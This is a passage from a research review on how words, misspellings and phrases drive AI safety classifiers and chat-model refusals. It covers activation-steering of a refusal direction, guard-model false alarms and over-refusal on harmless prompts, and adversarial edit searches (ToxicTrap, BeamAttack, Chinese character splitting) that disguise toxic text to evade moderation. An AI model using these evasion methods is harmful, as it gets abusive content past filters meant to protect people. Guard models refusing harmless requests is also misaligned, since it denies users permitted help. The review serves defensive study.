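| Gemma-4-E2B | 4% | +9 | +7 | +18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4% | +7 | +4 | +11 |

Each prompt's harm word stayed the same across the three positions, so the insertion size and harmful share did not change. Position alone made a large difference, and the middle was the weakest position in every model. Qwen3.5-2B never named a word placed at the start with the required certainty, yet its refusal rate rose by 21 points, so a word can affect a model even when the model cannot name it.

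Words already in a request can also affect refusal. The researchers took harmless prompts that the models often refused and replaced one ordinary word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points across the eight models. Replacing a word that seemed to have no influence on refusal changed the rate by at most 2 points. In 57 prompts, the influential part was a hedging phrase such as "what steps" or "without getting caught". Deleting it lowered refusal by 4 to 50 points, although the smallest drop, in Llama, could be due to chance.

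Deleting a phrase changes the request, and so did some of the synonyms. A language model that did not write the replacements judged that 61% of the prompts with a synonym kept the original request, compared with 86% of the prompts in the control condition. A more lenient judge accepted 79% of the prompts with a synonym. On the prompts that both judges accepted, the synonym lowered refusal by 2 to 16 points. The effect of wording alone is therefore probably smaller than the headline range suggests.

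### A shared signal in the activations

Different harm words might affect a model in unrelated ways, or they might all produce the same internal signal. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with a method they call crossed differencing. They combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, each made up of a harm word and a neutral word of similar length, such as "bomb" and "garden". For each prompt p and word pair w, they added each word to the end of the prompt and recorded the activations just before the model's answer. They then subtracted one set from the other:

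D_pw = (activations with the harm word) − (activations with the neutral word).

The subtraction removes whatever the two versions have in common, including the effect of having any extra word at the end. The researchers then split each difference into four parts:

D_pw = μ + A_p + B_w + I_pw.

Here μ is the average over all prompts and word pairs, A_p is the part specific to the prompt, B_w is the part specific to the word pair, and I_pw is the remainder. The example below uses invented values and reduces the activations to a single number.

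| | "bomb" minus "garden" | "illegal" minus "compass" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Prompt 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 4 | 2 | 3 |

The shared part μ is 3. Prompt 1 adds 1 and prompt 2 subtracts 1. "Bomb" adds 1 and "illegal" subtracts 1. These parts add up to every entry exactly, so I_pw is 0 throughout. In a real model, μ is a long list of numbers, so it has a direction as well as a size.

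In Qwen3.5-4B, the shared part was twice as large as the differences between words, measured by squared size. The researchers calculated the direction from some prompts and words and tested it on others. In 95% of the new combinations, the harm word moved the activations in that direction. At the position of the harm word itself, however, the activations differed mostly in ways specific to that word and barely predicted refusal.

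To test whether the shared signal influences the answer or is only a by-product, the researchers changed the activations directly. They subtracted 1.5 times μ while each model processed a prompt with an added harm word. Refusal fell by 9 to 28 points, which undid between 41% and 92% of the rise the word had caused. Adding the same amount to prompts without a harm word raised refusal by 4 to 39 points. Random directions of the same size changed refusal by at most 2 points. The signal therefore affects refusal, although the experiment cannot show whether safety training created it.

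These results all concern refusals by chat models, so they are indirect evidence about classifiers. A last-token probe on one of these models might well detect the same signal, since it reads activations at a similar position, but the study did not test any classifier this way.

### One word in a harmless prompt

The researchers then added each of 71,583 words to the end of a set of prompts and ranked the words by how far they moved Qwen3.5-4B's activations along the direction. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes ranked highest. Some of the lowest-ranked words reduced refusal.

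One test resembles inserting a harmful word into a harmless text. The researchers added each of ten top-ranked words to 20 harmless prompts, which the model had refused less than 1% of the time. The refusal rate rose to between 26% and 58%, depending on the word. With neutral words, it stayed at or below 2%, except for one word that produced a rate of 9%. The harmless prompts in this part of the study were 90 to 170 words long, so a single word made up about 1% of the text.

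It is debatable whether these refusals were correct. In nearly all of them, the model treated the added word as part of the request, and a polite question that ends in a slur is neither clearly harmful nor entirely innocent. But the refusals do show that harmful content can be detected even when it makes up only 1% of the text.

A word's effect also depends on the host text. In harmless prompts that already looked suspicious, "hack" had a stronger effect than 99% of the ranked words, and "bomb" a stronger effect than 97%. In plainly harmless prompts, "hack" fell to the middle of the ranking and "bomb" to the 70th percentile. Such words seem to work partly by confirming a suspicion that the rest of the text has raised, while slurs depend less on the surrounding text.

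The models also differ in which words trigger them. Correlations between the other seven models' word rankings ranged from 0.29 to 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order. Only 60 words were in the top 1% for all eight models. A list of words that trigger one model therefore doesn't reliably predict which words will trigger another.

### False alarms from harsh words

A classifier that flags every text containing an openly harmful word would also flag a question about how to kill a Python process. Röttger and colleagues released the test set XSTest in 2023 to expose this mistake. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes the set as having 250 safe prompts of ten types and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts. Words such as "kill" occur in both groups, so a classifier needs context to tell the safe prompts from the unsafe ones.

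Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) tested their guard model Arbiter on XSTest in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*. Arbiter writes out the strongest case that a prompt is safe and the strongest case that it is unsafe, then compares them. It wrongly flagged 12 of the 250 safe prompts (4.80%) and missed 3% of the unsafe ones. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that LR-Guard, a faster model trained to imitate Arbiter, wrongly flagged two fewer safe prompts and missed three more unsafe ones.

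| Guard model | False alarms | Missed unsafe prompts | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | 4.8% | 3.0% | 0.956 |
| LR-Guard | 4.0% | 4.5% | 0.953 |
| Llama Guard 3 | about 3.2% | 20.0% | 0.870 |
| Llama Guard 4 | about 6.8% | 22.5% | 0.833 |

The false alarm rates for the two Llama Guard models follow from their published precision and recall, and they show that F1 can be misleading on this test. Llama Guard 3 has a much lower F1 than Arbiter because it misses a fifth of the unsafe prompts, but it raises slightly fewer false alarms. How much Arbiter's method of arguing both sides contributes is unclear, because Islam and colleagues did not run a version without it on XSTest.

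A guard model can score well on XSTest and still raise many false alarms on other prompts. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan et al., 2026) compared 13 guard models on XSTest and on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts with alarming wording, such as "how to kill a mosquito". WildGuard had the highest F1 on XSTest, at 0.95, but it still flagged 23% of the PHTest prompts. The smaller of two Granite Guardian models flagged 72%. The largest ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but its F1 on XSTest was 0.41, so it apparently avoided false alarms by flagging very little.

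Lek and colleagues showed guard models the XSTest prompts a tenth at a time, from left to right, to see which words most affected the verdicts. Many guards jumped from a low probability of harm to near certainty when one alarming fragment appeared. In one prompt, the phrase about credit card details influenced the verdict most, and moving it could reverse the verdict.

A sudden jump in the predicted probability of harm can be justified, because a single phrase can make a prompt unsafe. Even in a harmless prompt, "How can I kill" sounds alarming until "a Python process" follows. The probability should fall once the harmless context appears, but the high false alarm rates on PHTest suggest that it often does not.

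The same paper presents a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, that is meant to depend less on isolated words. Instead of predicting a label from the text, it estimates how likely the text would be under each label:

s = log p(text | unsafe) − log p(text | safe).

LLaDA-Guard flags a text if its score s is above 0. Every token contributes to the score, so many words that fit a safe text can outweigh one that does not. LLaDA-Guard flagged 12% of the PHTest prompts, about half WildGuard's rate. It also raised no false alarms on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a chatbot. On that set, WildGuard, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian raised more false alarms as the number of trigger words increased. The harmless words in a long text could also outweigh a harmful one, though these tests did not measure that.

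Much milder words also cause false alarms. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a manual check of a guard model's errors, which included false alarms on figurative or innocent uses of "charge", "punish" and "burn it down".

The rule for combining token scores can add to the problem. One version of the guard model in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) flags a chatbot's response if the probability of harm reaches 0.91 at a single token, or 0.86 at three in a row. On a version of XSTest made up of responses, it had a false alarm rate of 14.1% and missed 14.1% of the unsafe responses. For the released version, which has its own decision rule, these rates were 5.4% and 6.4%. Both rates fell, so a stricter threshold alone cannot explain the improvement.

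### Slurs, quotations and group names

HateCheck, another test set by Röttger and colleagues, gives more direct evidence of how single words affect classifiers. It contains 3,728 short cases in 29 tests, each aimed at one feature of language, such as negation, harmless profanity or quoted hate. Many cases come from sentence templates with a gap for a group's name, which the researchers filled with the names of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people.

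Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models on HateCheck. The models' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 95% and 97%. Wang and Song then looked at 421 templates that exist for all seven groups. Changing only the name of the group changed Hy4 Preview's verdict in 10.5% of the hateful templates, compared with 0.9% to 6.2% for the other three models.

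The classifiers missed hateful sentences about women most often. Hy4's miss rate for them was 8.3 percentage points higher than for the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash's was 4.4 points higher. Hy4 treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike and did not flag it, but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex as a protected characteristic did not reliably close the gap.

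Because only one word in the sentence changed, these results isolate the effect of a single word on a classifier's verdict much better than the refusal experiments do. They also show that the deciding word in a hateful sentence can be harmless on its own, as "women" is.

False alarms on HateCheck often involve a slur or insult that the writer does not use as an attack. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reports the errors of three older models, averaged over several definitions of hate speech. One of them, Llama 3, wrongly flagged 94% of the cases that quote hate speech to criticise it, and 71% of those with reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves. It flagged only 6% of the cases with harmless profanity, so it apparently recognised harmless swearing far more reliably than harmlessly quoted slurs.

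Newer models do much better on quotations. Of the four that Wang and Song tested on them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash did worst, wrongly flagging 27 of 173 (16%). Its explanations often identified the words as a quotation but still cited them as the problem.

Reclaimed slurs remain difficult for safety classifiers. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four guard or moderation systems and four general models on 300 social media posts, each containing one of three slurs and labelled by at least five members of the relevant community. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Llama Guard 3 assigned largely the same categories of harm to reclaimed and derogatory uses. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

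Some of this disagreement comes from missing information, because the annotators were told to assume that the writer belonged to the group, which a guard model cannot determine from the post alone. WildGuard's developers also designed it for conversations with chatbots, not free-standing posts. But WildGuard did not separate the two uses at all, which looks more like a reaction to the word than a difficult judgement about the writer.

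Changing a classifier's instructions can reduce false alarms but also make real abuse easier to miss. Chance and Chang added a sentence to ShieldGemma's policy saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. The average probability of a violation that ShieldGemma assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones.

### Words with a hidden meaning

How hard an insertion is to detect depends on more than its size. Dog whistles, a kind of coded language, are harder to find than openly abusive words. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) defines them as expressions that seem innocent to most people but carry a harmful meaning for an in-group.

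Suppose some members of the gardening club privately call newcomers "dandelions". The sentence "We need fewer dandelions next spring" would then insult newcomers, but anyone who didn't know the code would read it as advice on weeding. A classifier whose training data did not include the code would score "dandelions" as low as a harmless word. Taking the maximum score would not help, because no score would be high. Shortening the notice would not help either, because the sentence seems harmless even on its own.

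*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (2023) compares Perspective API's scores for the same hateful sentences with different terms inserted. The researchers filled the gap in 237 hateful templates from HateCheck with a dog whistle, a slur or the ordinary name of a group, producing 7,665 sentences. The inserted terms were all short, so differences in size can explain little of the result.

Perspective API tended to miss dog whistles. More surprisingly, sentences with slurs had lower average toxicity scores than those with ordinary group names, and antisemitic slurs scored especially low. The paper suggests that, as with dog whistles, the API did not recognise some slurs as references to people. A word that any informed reader would find offensive can therefore escape detection if the classifier has not learned it. The study is from 2023 and covers one service, so its scores are weak evidence of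 how well current language models recognise particular terms.

*IYKYK* (2025), which examines extremist in-group language, reports that in earlier tests, language models explained dog whistles better when the prompt defined "dog whistle". But explaining a suspicious term is easier for a model than noticing one, because a request for an explanation already identifies the term.

More recently, *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested whether five language models could detect coded language in Chinese customer reviews without having it pointed out. The models were given a definition and some examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall but lower precision, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best F1. Most of these codes express ordinary complaints rather than hate, so the ranking may not apply to dog whistles. The trade-off between recall and precision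 probably does, since a model that flags hidden meanings more readily will also flag more that are not there.

Adding every known code to a word list would bring back the false alarms, because a dog whistle usually has an ordinary sense as well. In a gardening notice, "dandelions" nearly always means the plant. The list would also go out of date, because in-groups replace their codes as outsiders learn them. Even a correctly recognised code does not prove harm, since vulnerable people use coded language to protect themselves, as *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) points out. A classifier often needs more text to tell these uses apart. For example, a paragraph complaining that dandelions have taken over the committee would make the meaning much clearer than a single mention of them.

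## Word and character edits that disguise a harmful term

A dog whistle can get past a classifier because few people know its second meaning. An openly harmful word can also get past one if someone misspells it or replaces it with a less familiar synonym.

A disguise works best when only one word makes the text harmful. In the pooling illustration, a misspelling that lowered the only harmful token's score from 8 to −2 would lower the pooled score to −2 under every rule, including the maximum. The same edit to one word of an 80-word harmful passage would still leave 79 tokens that score 8.

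### How researchers search for an edit

Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, divide the search into four parts: a goal, a set of possible changes, constraints and a search strategy. Given a classifier F and a text x that it flags, the aim is to find an altered text x′ such that

F(x′) = harmless, and x′ passes every constraint.

The constraints are meant to preserve meaning and grammar. A program might require each new word to be the same part of speech as the old one, limit how many words can change, and use a separate language model to check that the edited text is similar in meaning to the original.

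Trying every combination of changes would take far too long, so the program first ranks the words by influence. It removes or masks each word w in turn and records how much the harm score s falls:

influence of w = s(x) − s(x without w).

It then works down the ranking. For each word, it generates changes, discards those that break a constraint and keeps the one that lowers the score most. It stops when the label flips or no allowed changes remain.

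Suppose a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 gives "Anyone who plants tulips is an utter idiot" a score of 0.92. Removing "idiot" lowers the score to 0.15, removing "utter" lowers it to 0.84, and removing any other word hardly changes it, so the program starts with "idiot". Replacing it with "genius" would lower the score to 0.05 but reverse the meaning, so a good constraint rejects it. With "fool", the sentence keeps its meaning but still scores 0.88. With "noodle", it scores 0.40, which is below the threshold, so the search ends after one changed word.

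Programs can edit characters, words or whole sentences. These invented examples all start from the same sentence.

| Level | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Insertion | Anyone who plants tulips is an utter idiiot |
| Character | Substitution | Anyone who plants tulips is an utter idiat |
| Character | Deletion | Anyone who plants tulips is an utter idot |
| Word | Insertion | Anyone who plants tulips is frankly an utter idiot |
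| Word | Substitution | Anyone who plants tulips is an utter noodle |
| Word | Deletion | Anyone who plants tulips is an idiot |
| Sentence | Rewriting | You would have to be short of brains to plant tulips |

People easily recognize "idot" as "idiot", but a classifier may miss it. Language models break an unfamiliar word into pieces, and the pieces of a misspelt insult may have little connection with the insult the classifier learned. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish, attributes that model's remaining failures on a hate speech test to this kind of surface disguise. Rewriting the text, by contrast, can remove every word that the classifier associates with harm.

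### Results against older classifiers

Bespalov and colleagues built ToxicTrap, a family of programs that search for edits that fool toxicity classifiers. They tested it on three classifiers based on BERT or its smaller relative DistilBERT. Two classified comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One labeled each comment as toxic or not, while the other was multilabel, with separate labels for insults, threats and other categories. An edit succeeded against the multilabel classifier only if it removed every toxic label at once. The third classifier labeled tweets as hateful, offensive or neither.

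The programs only edited toxic texts that the classifier had flagged, so the unsafe recall after the edits follows from the first two columns.

| Classifier | Recall before | Attack success rate | Recall after | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, single verdict | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| Comments, multilabel | 65.5% | 98.8% | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| Tweets | 96.6% | 72.2% | 26.8% | 19.4% |

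The success rates are very high, but the two comment classifiers already missed more than a third of toxic comments without any edits. The rates also depend on how extensively the program searches. Success on the tweets rose from 72% to 90% when the search used about nine times as many queries. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the classifiers were small and had not been trained to resist edits.

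In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) measured how small a successful edit can be. Their program, BeamAttack, replaced or deleted words in news articles, tweets and factual claims to change a misinformation classifier's verdict, and succeeded 97% of the time. At each step, it keeps many partly edited versions of a text instead of only the best one, which helps it avoid unnecessary changes.

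The program most often succeeded by changing one word. By Fazla and colleagues' count, single-word substitutions made up about 2,350 of 6,503 successes, or 36%, although they call these the majority. Longer texts often needed more changes. In news articles, which averaged 314 words, the program changed an average of 4.8% of the words, or about 15.

Finding a small edit can take many queries to the classifier. BeamAttack needed about 500 to 15,500 per text, depending on the task and the classifier, and it used the classifier's probabilities as well as its labels. A forum user who only sees whether a comment appears would have far less information.

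### Edits that also remove the harm

An edit that flips the classifier's label causes a missed detection only if the text is still harmful. In one of ToxicTrap's successful attacks, the program changed the crude word in a tweet complaining about a band's tour to "wild". The classifier stopped flagging the tweet, and most readers would agree that the edited version shouldn't be flagged.

The same problem affects BeamAttack much more seriously. Human judges checked a sample of its altered texts and found that only 7% kept the original meaning, while 63% had a different meaning and 30% were nonsense. The program takes its replacements from a language model that fills gaps in sentences, and a word that fits the gap may mean something different from the original. Changing "Tulips flower in December" to "Tulips flower in April", for example, turns a false claim into a true one, so a misinformation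 classifier should change its verdict.

Automatic checks did not reveal this. The judges' sample came from the fact-checking task, and 96% of it targeted a classifier already trained against edits. In that setting, BeamAttack succeeded 100% of the time and averaged 0.84 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similar meaning. If only edits that kept the meaning counted, the success rate would be about 7%. This standard is probably too strict, because an edit can change a false claim's meaning and leave it false, but the difference shows that a reported success rate can be much higher than the rate of real misses.

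In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) ran 25 search programs, including 20 versions of ToxicTrap, against three classifiers and collected 936,742 altered texts. They then filtered the texts in four steps to try to remove invalid edits, and human annotators checked 200 texts from each stage.

| Stage | Texts left | Toxic, by human check | Natural, by human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 936,742 | 88.5% | 79.6% |
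| Duplicates removed | 475,248 | 88.8% | 81.6% |
| Poor grammar removed | 425,048 | 88.7% | 80.9% |
| Unnatural wording removed | 401,782 | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Non-toxic texts removed | 264,672 | 94.2% | 86.0% |

About 28% of the texts collected for TaeBench survived filtering, though nearly half of the original collection were duplicates. The last step removed 137,110 texts by keeping only those that two models both classified as toxic. According to the human checks, only about 48,000 of the texts that entered this step were non-toxic, and about 15,000 of those remained afterwards, so roughly three quarters of the removed texts were probably toxic. This fraction is uncertain because the samples are small, but the filter clearly discarded many valid edits. The discarded edits would tend to be those that models are worst at recognising, so TaeBench may underestimate how well good disguises work.

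### Edits made for one classifier and tested on another

Zhu and colleagues next gave the filtered texts to four moderation systems that they had not used in the search. Edits that fool one classifier often fool others because classifiers trained on similar data learn similar associations. The table shows the percentage of toxic texts that each system missed.

| System | Comments, unedited | Comments, edited | Tweets, unedited | Tweets, edited |
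|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | 9.1% | 36.2% | 17.8% | 36.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 24.1% | 21.7% | 24.9% | 36.4% |
| Llama Guard | 43.8% | 77.2% | 26.8% | 67.4% |
| NeMo Guardrails | – | 8.9% | – | 7.3% |

Zhu and colleagues report attack success rates of up to 77% for edited texts. But Llama Guard missed 44% of the unedited toxic comments, so the edits account for only part of that 77%. OpenAI's service missed slightly fewer of the edited comments than of the unedited ones.

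The miss rates before and after editing also come from different sets of texts. The search programs edited only texts that the original three classifiers had flagged, and these were probably easier to recognise than the average toxic text. If so, the moderation systems would have missed fewer of these texts before the edits, and the edits increased misses by more than the table shows.

NeMo Guardrails, which used GPT-3.5 for its judgements, looks the most robust, but its low miss rate may partly reflect a tendency to flag anything odd. It flagged 60% of a set of harmless comments edited to look toxic to a classifier, while Llama Guard flagged 3%.

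### Edits that depend on the writing system

English spelling allows a few visual tricks, such as writing "rn" for "m". Chinese offers many more ways to disguise a word, because thousands of characters share sounds and many are made of parts that are characters themselves. The character for "add", for example, consists of the characters for "strength" and "mouth" side by side. A writer can separate the two parts, and a Chinese reader will still recognise the word.

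*Chinese Harm-Bench* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 texts, 5,000 of them real violations from a large Chinese social platform. The violations include gambling promotions, fraud and abuse, and some contain evasive spellings written by the users themselves. One abusive message replaces the word for "mother" with a similar-sounding word for "piano". DeepSeek-R1, the best model tested, had a macro-F1 of 0.73, or 0.80 when the prompt included rules written by professional annotators. Small models also did better when their training data included evasive examples.

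The benchmark has no unedited versions of its texts, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the spellings. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the verdicts of 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on original and edited versions of 980 Chinese texts. The edits either split characters into their parts or replaced parts with look-alike symbols from other scripts.

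Wang and colleagues' fixed edits raised the percentage of harmful texts missed by 6.1 points and the false alarm rate by 4.7 points. The effect was far smaller than in the ToxicTrap experiments, but ToxicTrap kept searching until it found an edit that worked.

Wang and colleagues also varied which part of the text they edited. Edits to the words that determine the label, such as an insult or the name of its target, hurt classification more than edits to the surrounding words. In the part of the benchmark they designed for this comparison, both regions had the same number of editable characters, so the difference came from which words the edits changed rather than how many.

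These edits do better than most on the validity test. Two people shown the altered characters without context identified the original 99% of the time. The labels are less reliable, because two annotators agreed only modestly on them before discussion (Cohen's kappa of 0.33).

### Training on edited texts

Adversarial training adds edited texts, with their correct labels, to a classifier's training data. Bespalov and colleagues found that this training lowered ToxicTrap's success rate from 98.8% to 71.7% on the multilabel classifier, from 99.3% to 60.3% on the single-verdict classifier, and from 72.2% to 11.2% on the tweets. The edits that still worked were larger. On the single-verdict classifier, they changed an average of 13.0% of the words, up from 6.8%.

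They also trained the tweet classifier on edits from five other search programs and then tested it with ToxicTrap, which succeeded just 6.1% of the time. This is encouraging, but the five programs also use misspellings and synonyms, so the classifier had already seen the kinds of edit ToxicTrap makes. The broader training also reduced average recall on ordinary tweets from 71% to 64%.

TaeBench allows a comparison of adversarial training on filtered and unfiltered examples. A DistilBERT classifier missed 75.0% of the edited comments before adversarial training, 14.6% after training on filtered examples, and 16.6% after training on the same number of unfiltered ones. For Detoxify, the miss rate fell from 54.3% to 23.3% with filtered examples and 22.9% with unfiltered ones. Invalid edits distort measurements of robustness, but a moderate number of them seems to do little harm in training.

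Including edited harmless texts in the training data did matter. After training on edited toxic comments alone, Detoxify's false alarm rate on edited harmless comments rose from 1.6% to 23.0%, apparently because it had learned to associate odd wording with toxicity. When the researchers balanced the training data with edited harmless comments, the rate fell to 4.0% and the miss rate stayed at 22.9%. Balancing worked less well for DistilBERT, which still flagged 53% of the edited harmless comments.

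*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a similar side effect in a small guard model trained on disguised requests. The model wrongly flagged 13.9% of harmless Russian requests that had been edited, compared with 1.6% of unedited ones.

The same paper shows that the benefit of training can be narrow. An early version of the model trained on one scheme for replacing letters, but it missed 67.5% of harmful requests disguised with a scheme that differed in only a few letters. After the developers matched the two schemes and adjusted the mix of training examples, the model missed 12.5%. Several things changed between the versions, so fixing the mismatch may not explain the whole improvement. The final model still missed 30.7% of harmful requests rewritten in an informal style, more than twice the rate for letter replacements.

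People keep inventing disguises, so in *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) update a toxicity classifier each time a new kind appears. Ordinary retraining can make a classifier worse at detecting earlier kinds, so they keep some old examples and train the new version to represent them much as the old version did. They also give the classifier a language model's interpretation of what each disguised text might mean, along with the text itself. In their tests, this worked better than fixed classifiers and other methods of continual training.

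### Restoring or rewriting the text first

Another defence changes the text before the classifier scores it. The Polish system in *Baszta* applies fixed rules that turn look-alike letters back into ordinary ones, close up gaps inside words and shorten runs of repeated letters. It doesn't restore missing accents, because a program cannot do so reliably and the classifier works well without them. Rules like these can correct a misspelling such as "idiiot", but not the substitution of a different word, such as "noodle" for "idiot".

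Chai and colleagues use a language model to counter both word and character edits. The model writes N new versions of the text with the same meaning, and the classifier scores the original and the new versions. The system flags the text if the average score exceeds the threshold. An edit that hides a harmful term from the classifier in one version is unlikely to survive in all of them.

The test used tweets about news events, and the classifier had to recognise rumours. The attacker knew the details of the classifier. The table gives the attack success rate for one search program at each level and for one that works at several levels.

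| Level of edit | BERT alone | BERT with rewriting | Five classifiers with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 56.9% | 16.0% | 12.1% |
| Word | 58.3% | 16.4% | 15.2% |
| Sentence | 43.6% | 23.3% | 15.0% |
| Several levels | 75.0% | 31.9% | 19.7% |

With BERT, rewriting cut the success of character and word edits by almost three quarters, but cut the success of sentence edits by less than half. This makes sense because rewriting easily corrects a misspelling, while an already rephrased text has no single odd word to correct.

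The first column is weak evidence about which level is most dangerous, since each row tests only one program and results for the same level vary widely. In earlier studies that Chai and colleagues collected, sentence rewriting succeeded 15.7% of the time against a misinformation classifier and 90.7% against a hate speech classifier.

Their full system also weights the scores. Five classifiers score every version, which gives a table of scores, and the system computes

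final score = Σ w_mn p_mn,

where p_mn is classifier m's score for version n and the weights w_mn add up to 1. A version gets less weight if the classifiers disagree about it, and a classifier gets less weight if its scores vary a lot between versions that should mean the same. A small neural network then refines these weights. The researchers trained the classifiers and this network in turn on edited texts, using separate data for each.

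The full system's accuracy was 85.6% under the three kinds of attack it had trained on and 82.9% under the multi-level attack, which it had not trained on. Without adversarial training, its accuracy was 81.7% and 79.3%. The researchers also gave competing methods five classifiers and a way to generate several versions. One of these methods reached 82.1% under the multi-level attack, so much of the benefit probably comes from combining many scores, and less from the particular weights.

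Chai and colleagues also prove that more versions should help. For a single classifier with equal weights,

probability of a correct verdict ≥ 1 − σ² / [(N + 1)δ²],

where σ² is the variance of the scores and δ is the distance between their expected value and the threshold. If σ² is 0.04 and δ is 0.2, nine new versions guarantee a correct verdict at least 90% of the time. But the proof treats the scores as independent and gives the original text the same expected score as the new versions. An attacker chooses the original precisely because it scores low, and versions by the same language model may share its mistakes, so the real benefit of each extra version is probably smaller.

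The rewriting must also preserve the harm. If the language model turned "utter noodle" into "a little silly", the average score would fall because the new text really was milder. Chai and colleagues chose an open Llama model because many advanced models refuse to work with harmful text.

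## Harmful phrases and sentences in ordinary text

When a single word carries the harm, misspelling it or replacing it with a synonym can hide that harm from a classifier. A phrase such as "waste of space" is harmful only because of how its words combine, since none of them is an insult by itself. A sentence can also name a target, make an accusation or give an instruction. The extra words often help a classifier, but they can also express something harmful without using any wording that looks harmful.

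### Finding the harmful part of a comment

Toxic Spans, a research competition, was the first large test of whether programs can find harmful stretches of text. To build it, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2021, *SemEval-2021 Task 5*) took 10,629 English reader comments that most raters had already judged toxic, and had up to seven people highlight the words responsible in each one. Anyone who thought that the whole comment was toxic, or that none of it was, ticked a box instead of highlighting words.

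A character counts as toxic if a majority of the raters highlighted it, and this rule can shorten phrases. If two of three raters highlight only "useless" in "you useless lot" and the third highlights all three words, the official answer is just "useless". A phrase can also disappear completely. The comment "Fits the despicable piece of trash like a glove" has no toxic span in the official answers, perhaps because the raters chose different parts of it or ticked the box. Agreement between raters was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 on a first sample of 35 comments and above 0.55 on larger ones.

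Programs received a character-level F1 score for each comment. If the official span is "you useless lot" (15 characters) and a program marks only "useless" (7 characters), its precision is 100%, its recall is 47% and its F1 is 0.64. For a comment with no official span, a program scored 1 if it marked nothing and 0 otherwise.

On Toxic Spans, the best of 91 teams averaged 70.8 out of 100, and the median team averaged 67.6. A list of words that were common inside the highlighted spans and rare outside them scored 65.0 and had higher precision than the best team. Toxic Spans therefore mostly tests whether a program can spot rude words. Most spans in the training data are single words such as "stupid" and "idiot", and the average span in the test data is 8 characters long, in comments that average 186 characters.

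Programs had more trouble with phrases. They often left out small words, such as the "of" in "piece of crap", and the rarer long spans depended more on context. Palliser Sans and Rial Farràs (2021), in *HLE-UPC at SemEval-2021 Task 5*, combined information from several layers of a language model to try to catch expressions whose individual words are harmless. This improved their program, but its score of 68.5 was still only a few points above the word list's.

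Some teams trained a classifier on whole comments, with no words highlighted, and then marked the words that most influenced its classification. The best of these programs scored 59.9, so a whole-comment classifier apparently relies largely on the same words that people highlight.

### Newer results on spans

More recently, *Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) tested language models on the same kind of task. Annotators marked the toxic part of 5,506 English texts. At least half of the marked spans were one word long, but in a third of the texts the annotators marked the whole sentence. SpanBERT, a variant of BERT designed to predict stretches of text, reached an F1 of 0.70 after fine-tuning. Without any examples, GPT-4o reached 0.65, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.53 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 0.33. Of the words Llama marked, 66% were toxic, but it found only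 22% of the toxic words.

*ParsHate* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) comes closest to testing phrases and clauses. Three native speakers labeled 10,000 Persian tweets and highlighted the shortest stretch of text that justified each hate label. This was usually a few hateful words when the hate was explicit, but a clause of several words in 57% of implicit cases.

| | Explicit hate | Implicit hate |
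|---|---|---|
| Highlighted share of the tweet's characters | 17% | 31% |
| Agreement between annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Span F1 of a fine-tuned Llama 3 | 0.58 | 0.14 |

The implicit spans took up almost twice as much of the tweet as the explicit ones, but the model was far worse at finding them. With explicit hate, it usually found the right area but got the boundaries wrong, while 80% of its failures on implicit hate came from marking nothing. For example, it marked nothing in a tweet saying that a politician "gives off a sense of killing" when he gets angry, though the annotators had highlighted that phrase.

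Much of the difficulty seems to come from missing background knowledge. About half of the implicit tweets allude to a historical event or public figure, and the model had an F1 of 0.02 when classifying those tweets as hateful or not, compared with 0.84 for explicit hate. The human annotators also disagreed most about the allusions, so some of the labels may be debatable.

Evidence about phrases is thin. All these span scores come from texts that people had already judged toxic or hateful, so they measure how well a program locates harm, not how often it flags harmless texts. None of the studies adds a phrase of three or four words to a harmless text to see whether a classifier flags the result. The experiments on hedging phrases such as "without getting caught" did change one phrase at a time, but they measured chatbot refusals. Span labels are also scarce. *ToxiTrace* (2026), a study of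 Chinese text, describes existing datasets as having only whole-text labels. This overstates the problem, given the English and Persian collections above, but its developers did have to use a language model to mark toxic spans for training.

### Sentences judged alone and in a list

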